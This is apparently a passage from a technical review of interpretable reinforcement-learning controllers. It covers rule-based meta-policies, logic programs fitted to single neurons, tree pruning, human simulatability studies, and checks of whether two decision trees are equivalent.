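Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, combined a short rule list with neural skills in a system called NEXUS. The list is the "meta-policy", the part that decides which skill is in control. One of the test games is Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Its rules are:

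- if oxygen is low OR all divers are on board, surface
- otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight enemies
- otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers
- otherwise, fight enemies

NEXUS goes through its list of rules at every step, so the rules always determine which skill is running. Each skill is a neural network with its own reward, and all the skills learn from the same recorded play. A language model drafts the rewards and the rules from the game's manual, and a person checks and corrects them. The networks receive a list of objects and their positions instead of images.

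The list is far shorter than one from NUDGE, the earlier system whose rules choose individual actions:

| System | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The comparison makes NEXUS look better than it should, because NUDGE's rules cover everything down to the joystick actions, while the count for NEXUS leaves out the three networks. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They did not test whether people understand the controllers better.

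On Seaquest, NEXUS scored higher than ordinary networks and rescued more divers, whereas the ordinary networks mostly shot enemies. A version with a neural meta-policy also did well, so much of this gain probably comes from the separate rewards rather than the rules. The rules mattered more when the experimenters removed all enemies after training. On Seaquest, the versions with rules then improved, while the fully neural version was less robust. On Kangaroo, a climbing game, the version with the fixed rule list performed worse after the same change.

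A third version mixes rules with learning. The rules decide which skills are allowed, and a network picks the allowed skill with the highest expected return. In Seaquest, fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed if a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. Low oxygen is sufficient for surfacing in the fixed list, but here it only permits surfacing, so the submarine may go on fighting until it runs out of air. The rules do guarantee that the surfacing skill never runs while oxygen is plentiful and divers are still missing.

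Even with the fixed list, the rules explain only part of the behaviour. Emunds and colleagues claim to explain why the controller picks a skill and which goal the skill's training rewards, but not how the skill pursues that goal. If oxygen is low, a reader can be certain that the network called "surface" has control. This does not establish that the submarine will go up, because the name describes the reward used in training and not what the network does in a particular state. A linear formula at a leaf also leaves the action open, but a reader can calculate the formula's range of outputs much more easily than a network's.

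The last rule in the list shows the gap clearly. When no enemy is close and no diver is available, it selects "fight enemies", even if there are no enemies on the screen. The rule applies as written, but the network alone determines what the submarine does next.

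## Reading single neurons as logic programs

Wang and colleagues fit trees to single neurons, so the trees describe internal signals instead of actions. A reader therefore needs to know how closely each tree fits its signal and what that signal does in the controller.

### From states to paths and back

Wang and colleagues fitted one tree to each neuron in a single layer, using 100 recorded runs per controller. They limited the trees to a depth of 3 and required every leaf to hold at least 10 per cent of the recorded states. A logic program, in their terms, is the set of conditions along one path through a tree. They then trained a classifier to predict the path from the neuron's output alone.

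The classifier is for cases where nobody can measure the true state while the controller runs. For example, a car that steers by camera may have no direct measurement of its distance from the middle of the lane. But the neuron's output may not identify the path, because the tree maps several features to one number. Suppose a neuron in a cart-pole controller outputs about 0.8 when θ > 0.05, about 0.7 when θ ≤ 0.05 AND ω > 0, and about 0.1 otherwise. An output of 0.1 points clearly to the last path, but 0.75 could come from either of the others.

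Wang and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy as the share of conditions in the inferred paths that were true of the actual state. The share was 24 to 47 per cent for a pendulum, 48 to 59 per cent for a running robot and 52 to 62 per cent for a car, depending on the type of network. Picking a branch at random at every test would get about half of the conditions right.

They also joined the programs inferred for different neurons with AND. The reported rate of contradictions was between 10 and 51 per cent. For example, one program might require a feature to be at most 3 while another requires it to be at least 4. No state can satisfy both conditions, so at least one program must be wrong. An engineer who can measure the state should therefore follow the tree directly and ignore the classifier.

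### Three measures of a clean match

A network is easiest to read if each neuron responds to one path and no other neuron responds to that path. Researchers call such a network disentangled. Wang and colleagues measure disentanglement in three ways.

Response variance measures how much a neuron's output varies while the state stays on one path:

variance = average of Var(z / Z) over all time steps on a path, then over the neuron's paths, then over all neurons

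Here z is the neuron's output and Z scales it by the neuron's range. Lower variance is better, and it is 0 for a path if the scaled output is the same whenever the state follows that path. If the scaled output is 0.2 half the time and 1 the other half, the variance is 0.16.

The mutual information gap compares neurons. The mutual information I(z; P) is the amount by which knowing the output z reduces uncertainty about whether the state follows path P. It cannot exceed the entropy H(P), which is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the neuron. For each path, the gap compares the most informative neuron with the runner-up:

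gap = [I(z_best; P) − I(z_next; P)] / H(P)

The score for the network is the average over the paths of all its trees, and higher is better.

Correlated paths distort this score. Suppose one neuron's tree has the path θ > 0.05 and another's has θ > 0.06. Almost the same states follow both paths, so each neuron is also informative about the other's path and the gap is close to zero. Yet neither neuron responds to two different things. The correction therefore counts only what a competing neuron reveals about P beyond what its own best-matching path, Q, already reveals. It replaces I(z; P) with

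I(z; P) − I(z; P; Q)

where the last term is the information that all three share. Wang and colleagues could not calculate this exactly, so they used a lower bound, the larger of 0 and I(z; P) − I(P; Q). Underestimating the competitor makes the gap larger, so the published gaps may be too high.

The correction also hides duplicate neurons. For example, two identical neurons that switch on exactly when θ > 0 have a gap of 0 without the correction and 1, the best possible score, with it. A high gap therefore does not show that only one neuron does a given job.

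Modularity measures whether a neuron is informative about paths other than its best match, P*. If there are K paths in total and I′ is the corrected information,

modularity = 1 − [sum of I′(z; P)² over the other paths] / [(K − 1) × I(z; P*)²]

averaged over the neurons. Dividing by K − 1 makes high scores easy to get. With 21 paths, a neuron that is just as informative about a second path as about its best match still scores 0.95. All the networks in the main comparison scored between 0.90 and 0.99.

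### Small networks on three tasks

The three tasks were balancing a pendulum with a motor, running in Half Cheetah, and keeping a simulated car in its lane using camera images. The trees described layers of only four neurons for the pendulum, ten for Half Cheetah and eight for the car, though the LSTM has two values per neuron.

Wang and colleagues compared six types of network. One was an ordinary fully connected network. Two were common types with memory, GRU and LSTM, and two had memory that changes continuously over time, ODE-RNN and CfC. The sixth, the neural circuit policy (NCP), also works in continuous time but has sparse connections, so each neuron receives input from only a few others. Two members of the team had helped develop NCPs.

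| Network | Gap, pendulum | Gap, Half Cheetah | Gap, driving | Variance, pendulum | Variance, Half Cheetah | Variance, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| GRU | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
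| CfC | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| NCP | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.007 |

The NCP had the largest gap on every task, but its lead on the pendulum depends on the tree settings. When every leaf had to hold 20 per cent of the states instead of 10, the fully connected network scored 0.380 and the NCP 0.343.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether networks with better scores also had simpler explanations, judged by the number of paths, their length and the number of new symbols. The table gives the range of the three rank correlations. A positive value means that better scores went with simpler explanations:

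| Measure | Pendulum | Half Cheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gap | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Response variance | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Modularity | −0.11 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

They conclude that the gap is the most consistent measure and that the agreement may improve on harder tasks. The evidence for the second claim is weak because the correlations on the driving task compare only six networks. With six networks, chance alone produces a correlation of 0.77 or higher about one time in 20.

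Several of the rules look sensible. For example, the tree for one NCP neuron in the pendulum controller has five paths. It splits angular velocity at −0.33 and 0.44, then splits the fastest clockwise swings by angle at −1.31 and 1.44, which separates angles near upright from those lower down on either side.

In Half Cheetah, one neuron's output rises and falls with the phases of the gait, and its tree tests the angle of the back thigh and the angular velocity of the front shin. Another neuron's output becomes extreme when the robot is about to flip forward. Over the four steps after an extreme output, the average running reward per step fell from 7.1 to 5.0, whereas at other times it rose from 5.4 to 6.7. An engineer could use this neuron as a warning signal even if it doesn't help cause the flip.

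### Scoring neurons against their own trees

The gap and modularity come from research on other networks, often image models, where the factors that a neuron might represent, such as colour or shape, are known in advance. Nobody has a list of such factors for a controller, so Wang and colleagues fit trees to the neurons' outputs and score the same neurons against the trees' paths. A large gap shows that the neurons match different paths, but it doesn't show that the controller uses any of those paths as a strategy. The measures of simplicity also come from these trees, so their correlation with the gap is not an independent check.

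The trees can also confuse features that occur together. Suppose a neuron responds to bends in the road, and the car always slows for bends. A tree might then describe the neuron with the rule "speed ≤ 7.4", which would fit the recordings but fail when the car drove slowly along a straight road. The risk is greater in the driving task because the network receives only images, while the trees test quantities that people chose, such as speed and heading. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these quantities may not be enough to describe what the network has learned.

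### Removing and overriding neurons

The same paper includes one experiment that removes neurons from the network, one at a time. The driving NCP had eight neurons in the layer under study, and the logic programs suggested that three of them were unimportant. Two depended mostly on speed, and the tree for the third found no useful test. With any one of these three removed, the car still covered at least 97 per cent of the route before crashing, compared with 3 to 29 per cent when any one of the other five was removed.

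The programs therefore helped to predict which neurons the car could do without, but this does not confirm the conditions in the remaining programs. For example, the program for one essential neuron checks only whether the car's heading error is above 0.05. Removing that neuron would do just as much harm if it actually responded to something that usually accompanies a heading error. A more direct test would be to set the neuron to its "heading error above 0.05" output while the car is pointing straight ahead, and see whether the car steers as if correcting an error.

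*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) gives formulas for neurons in somewhat larger networks, with three layers of 64 neurons. One LunarLander neuron was active almost exactly when both legs touched the ground. The paper interprets another as a detector of "high-energy" states, in which the craft is high up or moving fast. But that neuron's formula is also true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the horizontal velocity is between −0.34 and 0.48, so a craft hovering just above the ground satisfies it too.

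To test a neuron's causal effect, Jiang and colleagues changed the lander's state rather than the neuron itself. They moved the lander from the right of the landing pad to the left, which switched off a neuron whose formula mainly meant "on the right". The controller then fired the main engine instead of the left one. However, the new position also changed the input to the rest of the network, so other neurons could have caused the change of engine. They also found that formulas matched neurons less well as the networks got wider, even though all the networks solved the task.

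Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, overrode single neurons in controllers for cars and walking robots. For each aspect of movement, such as the rate of turning, they picked the neuron whose output fluctuated at the frequencies closest to those of the movement, then held its output at a chosen value. By controlling a few such neurons together, they made a two-legged robot crouch, jump and do backflips, although its training had rewarded only walking forward. In a driving test, the success rate rose from 75 to 95 per cent when a person could trigger these neurons. The experiments show that individual neurons can affect movement, but a label such as "turning rate" doesn't specify the conditions under which the neuron normally becomes active.

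A rhythm that matches the gait is weaker evidence that a neuron helps produce the gait. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) set the memory of walking controllers to zero. The less robust controllers kept walking, apparently because they relied more on their sensors than on memory. The gait neuron in Half Cheetah could likewise follow the robot's steps without producing them.

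In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), intervening on one group of neurons in a navigation controller reduced up and down moves by 91 per cent, and intervening on another group reduced left and right moves by 42 per cent.

Research on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello has used both rules and interventions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how to find rule-like neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Earlier, Lin and colleagues had confirmed by intervention that certain neurons were responsible for predicting legal moves along particular board patterns. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for controllers with continuous states, which would involve fitting a logic program to a neuron and then overriding that neuron to see whether the controller behaves as the program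 implies.

### Larger controllers

Wang and colleagues also tried their method on a Decision Transformer, a larger type of network, already trained to run in Half Cheetah. They fitted trees to 128 of its internal values. The gap was 0.167, within the range of the small networks, but that many trees produce far more paths than a person can comfortably read. They did not test whether any of the 128 values affected the robot's movement.

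In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) fixed the outputs of groups of neurons in robot controllers with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which take camera images and written instructions as input. They chose the groups by the words associated with the neurons. In simulation, fixing the "fast" groups moved the robot's hand 28 per cent further on average than fixing the "slow" groups. These labels come from vocabulary, so they don't provide a logical condition on the state either.

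An object and its usual location are especially easy to confuse in such models. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, note that the two vary together in every learned feature, so adjusting one feature can't separate them. The researchers instead recorded a model's internal activity during one task and copied it into the model during another. One 3-billion-parameter model then followed the first task's movements in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, although the scene and the instruction required different ones.

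Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot arm after moving the block by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the arm went to the block's old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed on nothing. The copied activity therefore specified a location rather than the block, although the rule "grasp the block" would have fitted the original recordings equally well.

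## Pruning rules and testing whether people can follow them

An exact set of rules can still be too long to be useful to a reader. The drone trees mentioned earlier had about 1,800 leaves each, so at ten seconds per path rule, reading one tree would take five hours. But finding out what it does in a single state takes at most 15 comparisons, because the tree has depth 15. Engineers can prune such a tree if they accept some change in its behaviour. They then have to judge whether people can follow the result and whether the pruning removed anything important.

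### What the size measures leave out

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "simulatability", which can mean either how hard it is for a person to work out a single action by hand or how hard it is to read the whole controller. A tree's depth limits the work for one action, while the number of leaves is a better measure of the work of reading the whole tree.

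The measures can disagree, as the chain for the ten braking sensors shows when we set it beside a full tree of depth 4:

| Tree | Leaves | Depth | Conditions in all path rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of ten sensors | 11 | 10 | 65 | 5.9 |
| Full tree of depth 4 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 4 |

The chain has fewer leaves, the full tree is shallower, and their total lengths are almost equal. The chain is probably much easier to understand because it amounts to "brake if any sensor detects an obstacle", but none of the four numbers reflects this.

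Leaf counts also don't reflect what is in the leaves. The LunarLander controller that shrank to a single leaf has the best possible count, but that leaf holds a formula over eight features for each engine. Ringer and Tokic, who use the leaf count, concede that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its features are easier to understand.

Another stand-in is the time a computer takes to choose an action, but this can easily reflect the software rather than the controller. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) timed trees with 64 tests at 79 microseconds per action as plain Python programs and 236 microseconds in a standard machine learning library. The 2025 paper therefore first "unfolds" every controller, rewriting it as plain Python with each operation written out in order.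 Without this step, trees of very different sizes got almost the same score.

Even after unfolding, the time depends on which states come up, since the braking chain stops after one test if the first sensor detects an obstacle but needs all ten on a clear road. The 2025 paper also measures the program's size in bytes as a stand-in for the work of reading all of it, but a program scores worse on this measure if f₇ is renamed "angular_velocity".

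### Pruning by use and return

Ringer and Tokic's procedure starts with a tree distilled from a network and shrinks it in steps. One of its operations merges two neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which doesn't change the controller's actions. Merging removes less than checking each path for redundant conditions. In the small cart-pole tree that tests θ first, neighbouring leaves always give different actions, so merging would not shrink it, even though two of the path rules contain a redundant condition.

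The other operations can change what the controller does. The simplest cuts the tree off at a chosen depth and gives each new leaf the most common action among the recorded states that reach it. A second replaces a branch with a leaf if nearly all its states have the same action. It does this when 1 − Σp² is below a chosen limit, where each p is the share of the branch's states with a given action. If 95 per cent of the states have the action "push right" and 5 per cent have "push left", the result is 0.095. With a limit of 0.1, the branch becomes "push right", even if the other 5 per cent are the states where the pole is about to fall.

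The third method takes account of how the controller uses its branches:

1. Run the tree and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, the first batch has 32.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average return.
4. If the return is high enough, keep the change. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately, and so on, until only the nodes that the tree needs are back in place.
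5. Merge neighbouring leaves with the same action, count the visits again and choose a new batch.

When no candidates are left, the program retries the nodes it had to put back, and it stops once it can't remove any of them.

"High enough" depends on the previous tree's return, R_prev:

minimum return = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Here Δ is the largest drop in return allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest return allowed at any step, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scores 400, with Δ = 20 and Φ = 320, so Γ = 380. After a step that scores 390, the next tree must score at least 370. After one that scores 330, it must score at least 320, the floor. If pruning raises the return to 420, the next tree must score at least 380 rather than 400, so a lucky improvement doesn't block further pruning.

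The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses a different formula, the smaller of R_prev − Δ and Φ. With this formula, successive trees can score 330, then 310, then 290, and so on, so Φ is no longer a floor. Anyone who reuses the method should check which version their program contains.

### Returns before and after

The table gives the mean returns before pruning, when each tree could have up to 1,024 leaves:

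| Task | Network | Tree before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Half Cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous | 262 | 236 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| MountainCar, continuous | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Walker2D | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Some tasks needed far fewer leaves than the limit allowed. The MountainCar tree never grew beyond 340 leaves, even when it was allowed 2,048. On cart-pole, the last pruning step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its performance.

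For most tasks, the paper plots return against the number of leaves. Return usually declines slowly as the tree shrinks and then drops sharply. Acrobot's return rose for a while, possibly because the first branches to go had fitted noise in the recordings. The method based on visits and return did best on most tasks. The paper gives exact figures for some of its steps on the continuous version of LunarLander, where a score of 200 counts as success:

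| Leaves | Mean return | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves looks like the one to keep, since it is 97 per cent smaller than the original and still scores above 200. Part of its lead over neighbouring trees may be luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. If the spread is a standard deviation over episodes, even an average of 100 episodes would have a standard error of 9 to 16 points. The chosen tree therefore needs testing on new episodes.

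It is also unclear whether pruning beats training a small tree from the start. Paleja and colleagues' directly trained LunarLander trees scored 192 with 32 constant leaves and 258 with eight two-feature formulas. The two papers' set-ups may differ, so the comparison is only rough. Ringer and Tokic see the main advantage of pruning as the record it leaves of how the tree became small.

### Rare branches and the log of edits

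A branch that the controller seldom uses may be there for an emergency. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, so they measure the return after each edit. This check can't protect a branch that no test episode reaches, because removing it leaves every test run unchanged. The program also tries to remove such branches first.

Pruning can also remove branches that the tests do reach. Suppose a controller scores 400 in a normal episode, and one episode in 200 contains a danger that only one branch handles. Without that branch, the controller scores 0 in that episode, so its average score falls by 2 points, far less than the permitted 20. If each check uses 100 episodes, there is a 61 per cent chance that none contains the danger, and the edit would fail only if at least six did. The pruned controller would therefore almost certainly pass, and then crash about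 50 times in 10,000 episodes.

dtControl 2+ε calculates its permitted loss from a complete model, while Ringer and Tokic estimate theirs from a sample of runs, but in both cases an average can hide a rare disaster.

The log of edits helps because an engineer can search it for every removed branch that tested, say, the distance to an obstacle, and put those branches back. It also shows at which step the return began to fall. But the program removes nodes in batches, so a measured change in return may be the combined effect of up to 32 nodes. Pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 also puts nearly a thousand leaves in the log, so it takes about as long to read as the original tree. And an entry that shows no loss covers only the test episodes. An engineer could better protect the emergency rules by marking them as permanent before pruning, or by starting some test episodes in dangerous states.

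### What people could do with small trees

Ringer and Tokic didn't test whether people understood the pruned trees, and they call for user studies. The existing studies used trees that were small to begin with.

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a hardened cart-pole tree, a decision list and a network, and asked them to work out the action in five states with each. People were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to understand and use. The paper reports no accuracy scores. The network's weights had been reduced to on-off values to make the task easier, and when participants saw the original network afterwards, they said they would have given up. The size of the tree is uncertain because, according to the appendix, the best cart-pole trees had two leaves, but one printed there has two redundant tests and so must have had more.

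Paleja and colleagues measured accuracy by asking 34 people to calculate a driving controller's acceleration and lane change for three different inputs. People used a tree with formulas at its leaves, the same tree written out as one paragraph per path rule, and a network. They got more answers right with the tree than with the network, and they were faster with either the tree or the paragraphs than with the network. Rewriting the tree as rules made no significant difference on this task.

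Practice did not help either. People were fastest and most accurate on the first input, perhaps because they got tired or because the first input came from an early moment with fewer cars on the road. Showing people a picture of the traffic made no clear difference. The paper doesn't give the size of the trees people saw, and it describes the relationship between a tree's depth and its interpretability as unclear.

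*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest study. In it, 231 people recruited online watched four eight-second clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip, they chose the car's next actions from five options. They then repeated the task with the car's rules explained as a tree, a text, a simplified text or a program, depending on their group. The form for collecting the trees had room for at most seven tests and eight leaves.

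People with the tree got roughly one more answer right out of four than people with either text. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, so a high rating is poor evidence that someone can predict what a controller will do. People with little computer science experience, however, predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. One participant said the program only made them doubt their first answer.

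These studies support the claim that people can follow a small tree more easily than a network. They provide little evidence about how large a tree can get before that stops being true, because none of the three compared trees of different sizes. Another study, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), used trees with only two and three leaves and still added notes to the diagrams to make them easier to read. The pruned LunarLander tree, with 32 leaves, is four times as large as the largest tree that would fit in Tambwekar and colleagues' form.

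### One decision and a whole episode

Silva et al. and Paleja et al. tested whether people could work out one action when they knew the state. To predict a whole episode, the reader also has to know which state comes next. At ten seconds per decision, tracing a full cart-pole episode by hand would take 83 minutes, and after every step the reader would have to calculate how the cart and pole moved, using physics that the rules don't contain. Even with only two rules, as in the chattering cart, a reader can follow them without a mistake and still not expect the chattering.

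Tambwekar and colleagues came closer to this second task by having participants predict a set of actions from a moving scene, but each question covered only what the car would do next. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) describes a test of whole episodes, though without a tree. People watched ten recorded runs of a controller in a grid world, then guessed whether it would reach its goal from a new starting state. Groups of 17 to 21 people guessed right 63 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had chosen the recordings. Groups of ten, asked instead to pick out the controller's behaviour in the new setting, were right 4 to 36 per cent of the time. None of the tree studies included either question, so they can't show whether having the rules would have improved those guesses.

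## Comparing the rules of two controllers

After pruning, retraining or editing a tree, an engineer needs to know what changed. Reading the old and new rules side by side is a poor way to find out, because trees that look quite different can act alike, and altering one number can change the action in many states.

### Two trees for one controller

The small cart-pole tree used earlier to show redundant conditions tests the angle θ first. This one starts with the angular velocity ω:

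```
ω > 0.5?
    yes: push right
    no:  ω > −0.5?
             no:  push left
             yes: θ > 0?
                      yes: push right
                      no:  push left
```

To find out whether the angle-first tree and this velocity-first tree ever disagree, pair each path of one with every path of the other that ends in a different action. The trees disagree only if some state can follow both paths of a pair. Each tree has two paths for each action, so there are eight pairs to check:

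| Angle-first path | Velocity-first path | Feature that rules the pair out |
|---|---|---|
| θ ≤ 0, ω > 0.5: right | ω ≤ −0.5: left | ω |
| θ ≤ 0, ω > 0.5: right | −0.5 < ω ≤ 0.5, θ ≤ 0: left | ω |
| θ > 0, ω > −0.5: right | ω ≤ −0.5: left | ω |
| θ > 0, ω > −0.5: right | −0.5 < ω ≤ 0.5, θ ≤ 0: left | θ |
| θ ≤ 0, ω ≤ 0.5: left | ω > 0.5: right | ω |
| θ ≤ 0, ω ≤ 0.5: left | −0.5 < ω ≤ 0.5, θ > 0: right | θ |
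| θ > 0, ω ≤ −0.5: left | ω > 0.5: right | ω |
| θ > 0, ω ≤ −0.5: left | −0.5 < ω ≤ 0.5, θ > 0: right | ω |

No state can follow both paths in any row, so the two trees are the same controller.

Suppose somebody lowers 0.5 to 0.4 in the velocity-first tree. The angle-first path "θ ≤ 0, ω ≤ 0.5: left" now overlaps with the edited path "ω > 0.4: right", and the other seven pairs are still impossible. The trees therefore disagree only where θ ≤ 0 and 0.4 < ω ≤ 0.5. There the edited tree pushes right and the angle-first tree pushes left. The edit has no effect when the pole leans right, because both trees already push right at those speeds.

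### How many good trees are duplicates

Two trees are predictively equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. In 2025, McTavish and colleagues tested for this by comparing the trees' shortest DNFs. They applied the test to Rashomon sets, which in their experiments contained every tree of depth 3 or less whose error rate plus 0.01 per leaf was close to the lowest possible. On COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people released from prison will be arrested again, only 2,135 of about 12,785 trees were distinct in their predictions.

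That was still an overcount, because the method treats thresholds as independent symbols. It would even count the angle-first and velocity-first trees as different, since they disagree in the impossible case where θ > 0 and ω is above 0.5 but not above −0.5. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, corrected this by taking account of how thresholds on the same feature constrain each other. The table gives the average number of trees over five subsets of each data set:

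| Data set | All near-optimal trees | Without pointless last tests | Distinct, thresholds independent | Distinct, thresholds linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 | 641 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 | 436 |
| FICO (loan repayment) | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 | 752 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 | 4,267 |

On COMPAS, each distinct function appears as about 20 different trees. The correction made little difference on the Wisconsin data, but some duplicates may remain there because the method doesn't account for relationships between features. The Wisconsin features include the area, radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus, and two trees that differ only for nuclei with a large area and a small perimeter still count as distinct. The sine and cosine features in Acrobot would cause the same problem.

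### Why the order of tests is a poor guide to importance

The angle-first and velocity-first trees represent the same controller even though they have different roots, so the feature at the root is not necessarily the one that matters most.

A common numerical measure, Gini importance, has the same weakness. It credits each test with the amount by which it reduces impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a node's states with a given action. An example from McTavish and colleagues translates easily to cart-pole. Suppose a controller pushes right only if θ > 0 AND ω > 0, and each condition holds in half of the states, independently of the other:

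1. At the root, a quarter of the states have the action "push right", so the impurity is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.
2. The first test sends half of the states to a "push left" leaf with no impurity. In the other half, the actions are evenly split and the impurity is 0.5. The average is now 0.25, so the first test earns 0.125.
3. The second test removes the rest and earns 0.25.

Whichever feature comes second therefore looks twice as important. With ten relevant features and two irrelevant ones, equivalent trees gave very different rankings, and one relevant feature scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones.

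Shuffling a feature's values and measuring how the output changes avoids this problem, because the result depends only on the function. But duplicates can still distort importance averaged over a collection of trees, since a function represented by 20 trees counts 20 times. In a synthetic test with known importances, counting each function once reduced the error by more than a fifth for each of the three features.

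### The reply of September 2025

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev objected to the use of shortest formulas for comparing trees. Besides the computing cost, they pointed out that a function can have more than one shortest DNF. Their example has four variables, but three are enough. Suppose a controller raises an alarm whenever three yes-or-no sensors A, B and C don't all agree. Both of these formulas describe it, and no DNF has fewer terms:

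- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT C) OR (C AND NOT A)
- (B AND NOT A) OR (C AND NOT B) OR (A AND NOT C)

If the program returned different formulas for two equivalent trees, it would wrongly report a difference. It could never report two different functions as equal.

McTavish and colleagues had guarded against this by sorting the prime implicants and requiring the program to make the same choice every time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that the method is then correct, but argue that this consistency is hard to guarantee in practice. They don't report a case in which the program gave a wrong answer. They also note that comparing the full lists of prime implicants would avoid the problem, since each function has only one such list, though it can be exponentially long.

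Their own test, the one in the eight-row table, checks every pair of paths with different outputs and reports a difference if any pair is compatible. Before deciding whether a pair is compatible, the program combines all conditions on each feature, so it rejects ω > 0.5 AND ω ≤ −0.5 as impossible. The running time is at most proportional to the product of the two trees' sizes, times the size of the smaller tree.

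The path-pair test is much faster than the standard program for shortest formulas on trees designed to have many prime implicants. The standard program took 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev stopped it after almost 42 hours on one with 45. The path-pair test compared two trees of 1,203 nodes in 3.7 seconds and two of 6,003 nodes in under eight minutes.

Efficient equivalence checks predate the dispute. The 2026 paper traces them to work by Cockett in 1987, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite an unpublished 1998 report by Zantema. By contrast, finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given one is NP-hard.

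A collection of 12,785 trees has about 82 million pairs, so McTavish and colleagues avoid comparing every pair in full. They keep a short list of states on which the distinct trees found so far give different outputs. They run each new tree on these states and compare it in full only with a known tree that gives the same outputs, of which there is at most one. If the two trees differ, the comparison returns a state where they disagree, such as θ = −0.1 and ω = 0.45 for the edited cart-pole tree, and the researchers add that state to the list.

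The path-pair test works for any number of discrete actions. When the leaves are linear formulas, the engineer again has to decide how large a difference to ignore. The largest difference between two formulas is at a corner of the region where their paths overlap.

### Describing the disagreement

A yes-or-no answer about whether two trees agree is of little help to someone who has to approve a change. Xiao, Nguena Timo and colleagues (2020), in *An Approach to Evaluating Learning Algorithms for Decision Trees*, build a "distinguishing tree" that follows both trees at once. It records the test results so far and branches only when the next test in one of the trees has no recorded result. Each leaf represents a pair of compatible paths, one from each tree, and the leaves where the two outputs differ cover exactly the inputs on which the trees disagree.

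They define the construction for yes-or-no features, but it extends to thresholds if it records ranges. For the angle-first tree and the edited velocity-first tree, it looks like this after merging the leaves where both agree:

```
θ > 0?
    yes: same action
    no:  ω > 0.5?
             yes: same action
             no:  ω > 0.4?
                      yes: angle-first pushes left, edited tree pushes right
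                      no:  same action
```

Xiao and colleagues use the unmerged version to calculate a "degree of equivalence", the share of compatible pairs of paths that agree. Here it is 6 out of 7, or 86 per cent. The share of states in which the trees agree can be very different. If θ is equally likely to be on either side of 0, and ω is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the trees disagree in only 1.25 per cent of states. Lowering the edited threshold further, from 0.4 to 0, would make the region of disagreement five times as large without changing the degree of equivalence. The list of disagreeing paths is therefore more useful to an auditor than the score.

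### Updates that leave less to audit

Another approach is to prevent unnecessary changes in the first place. Ordinary retraining can produce an entirely new tree, so an auditor has to start again. Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, instead look for an updated tree that minimises

errors + α × (number of nodes) + β × (number of new nodes).

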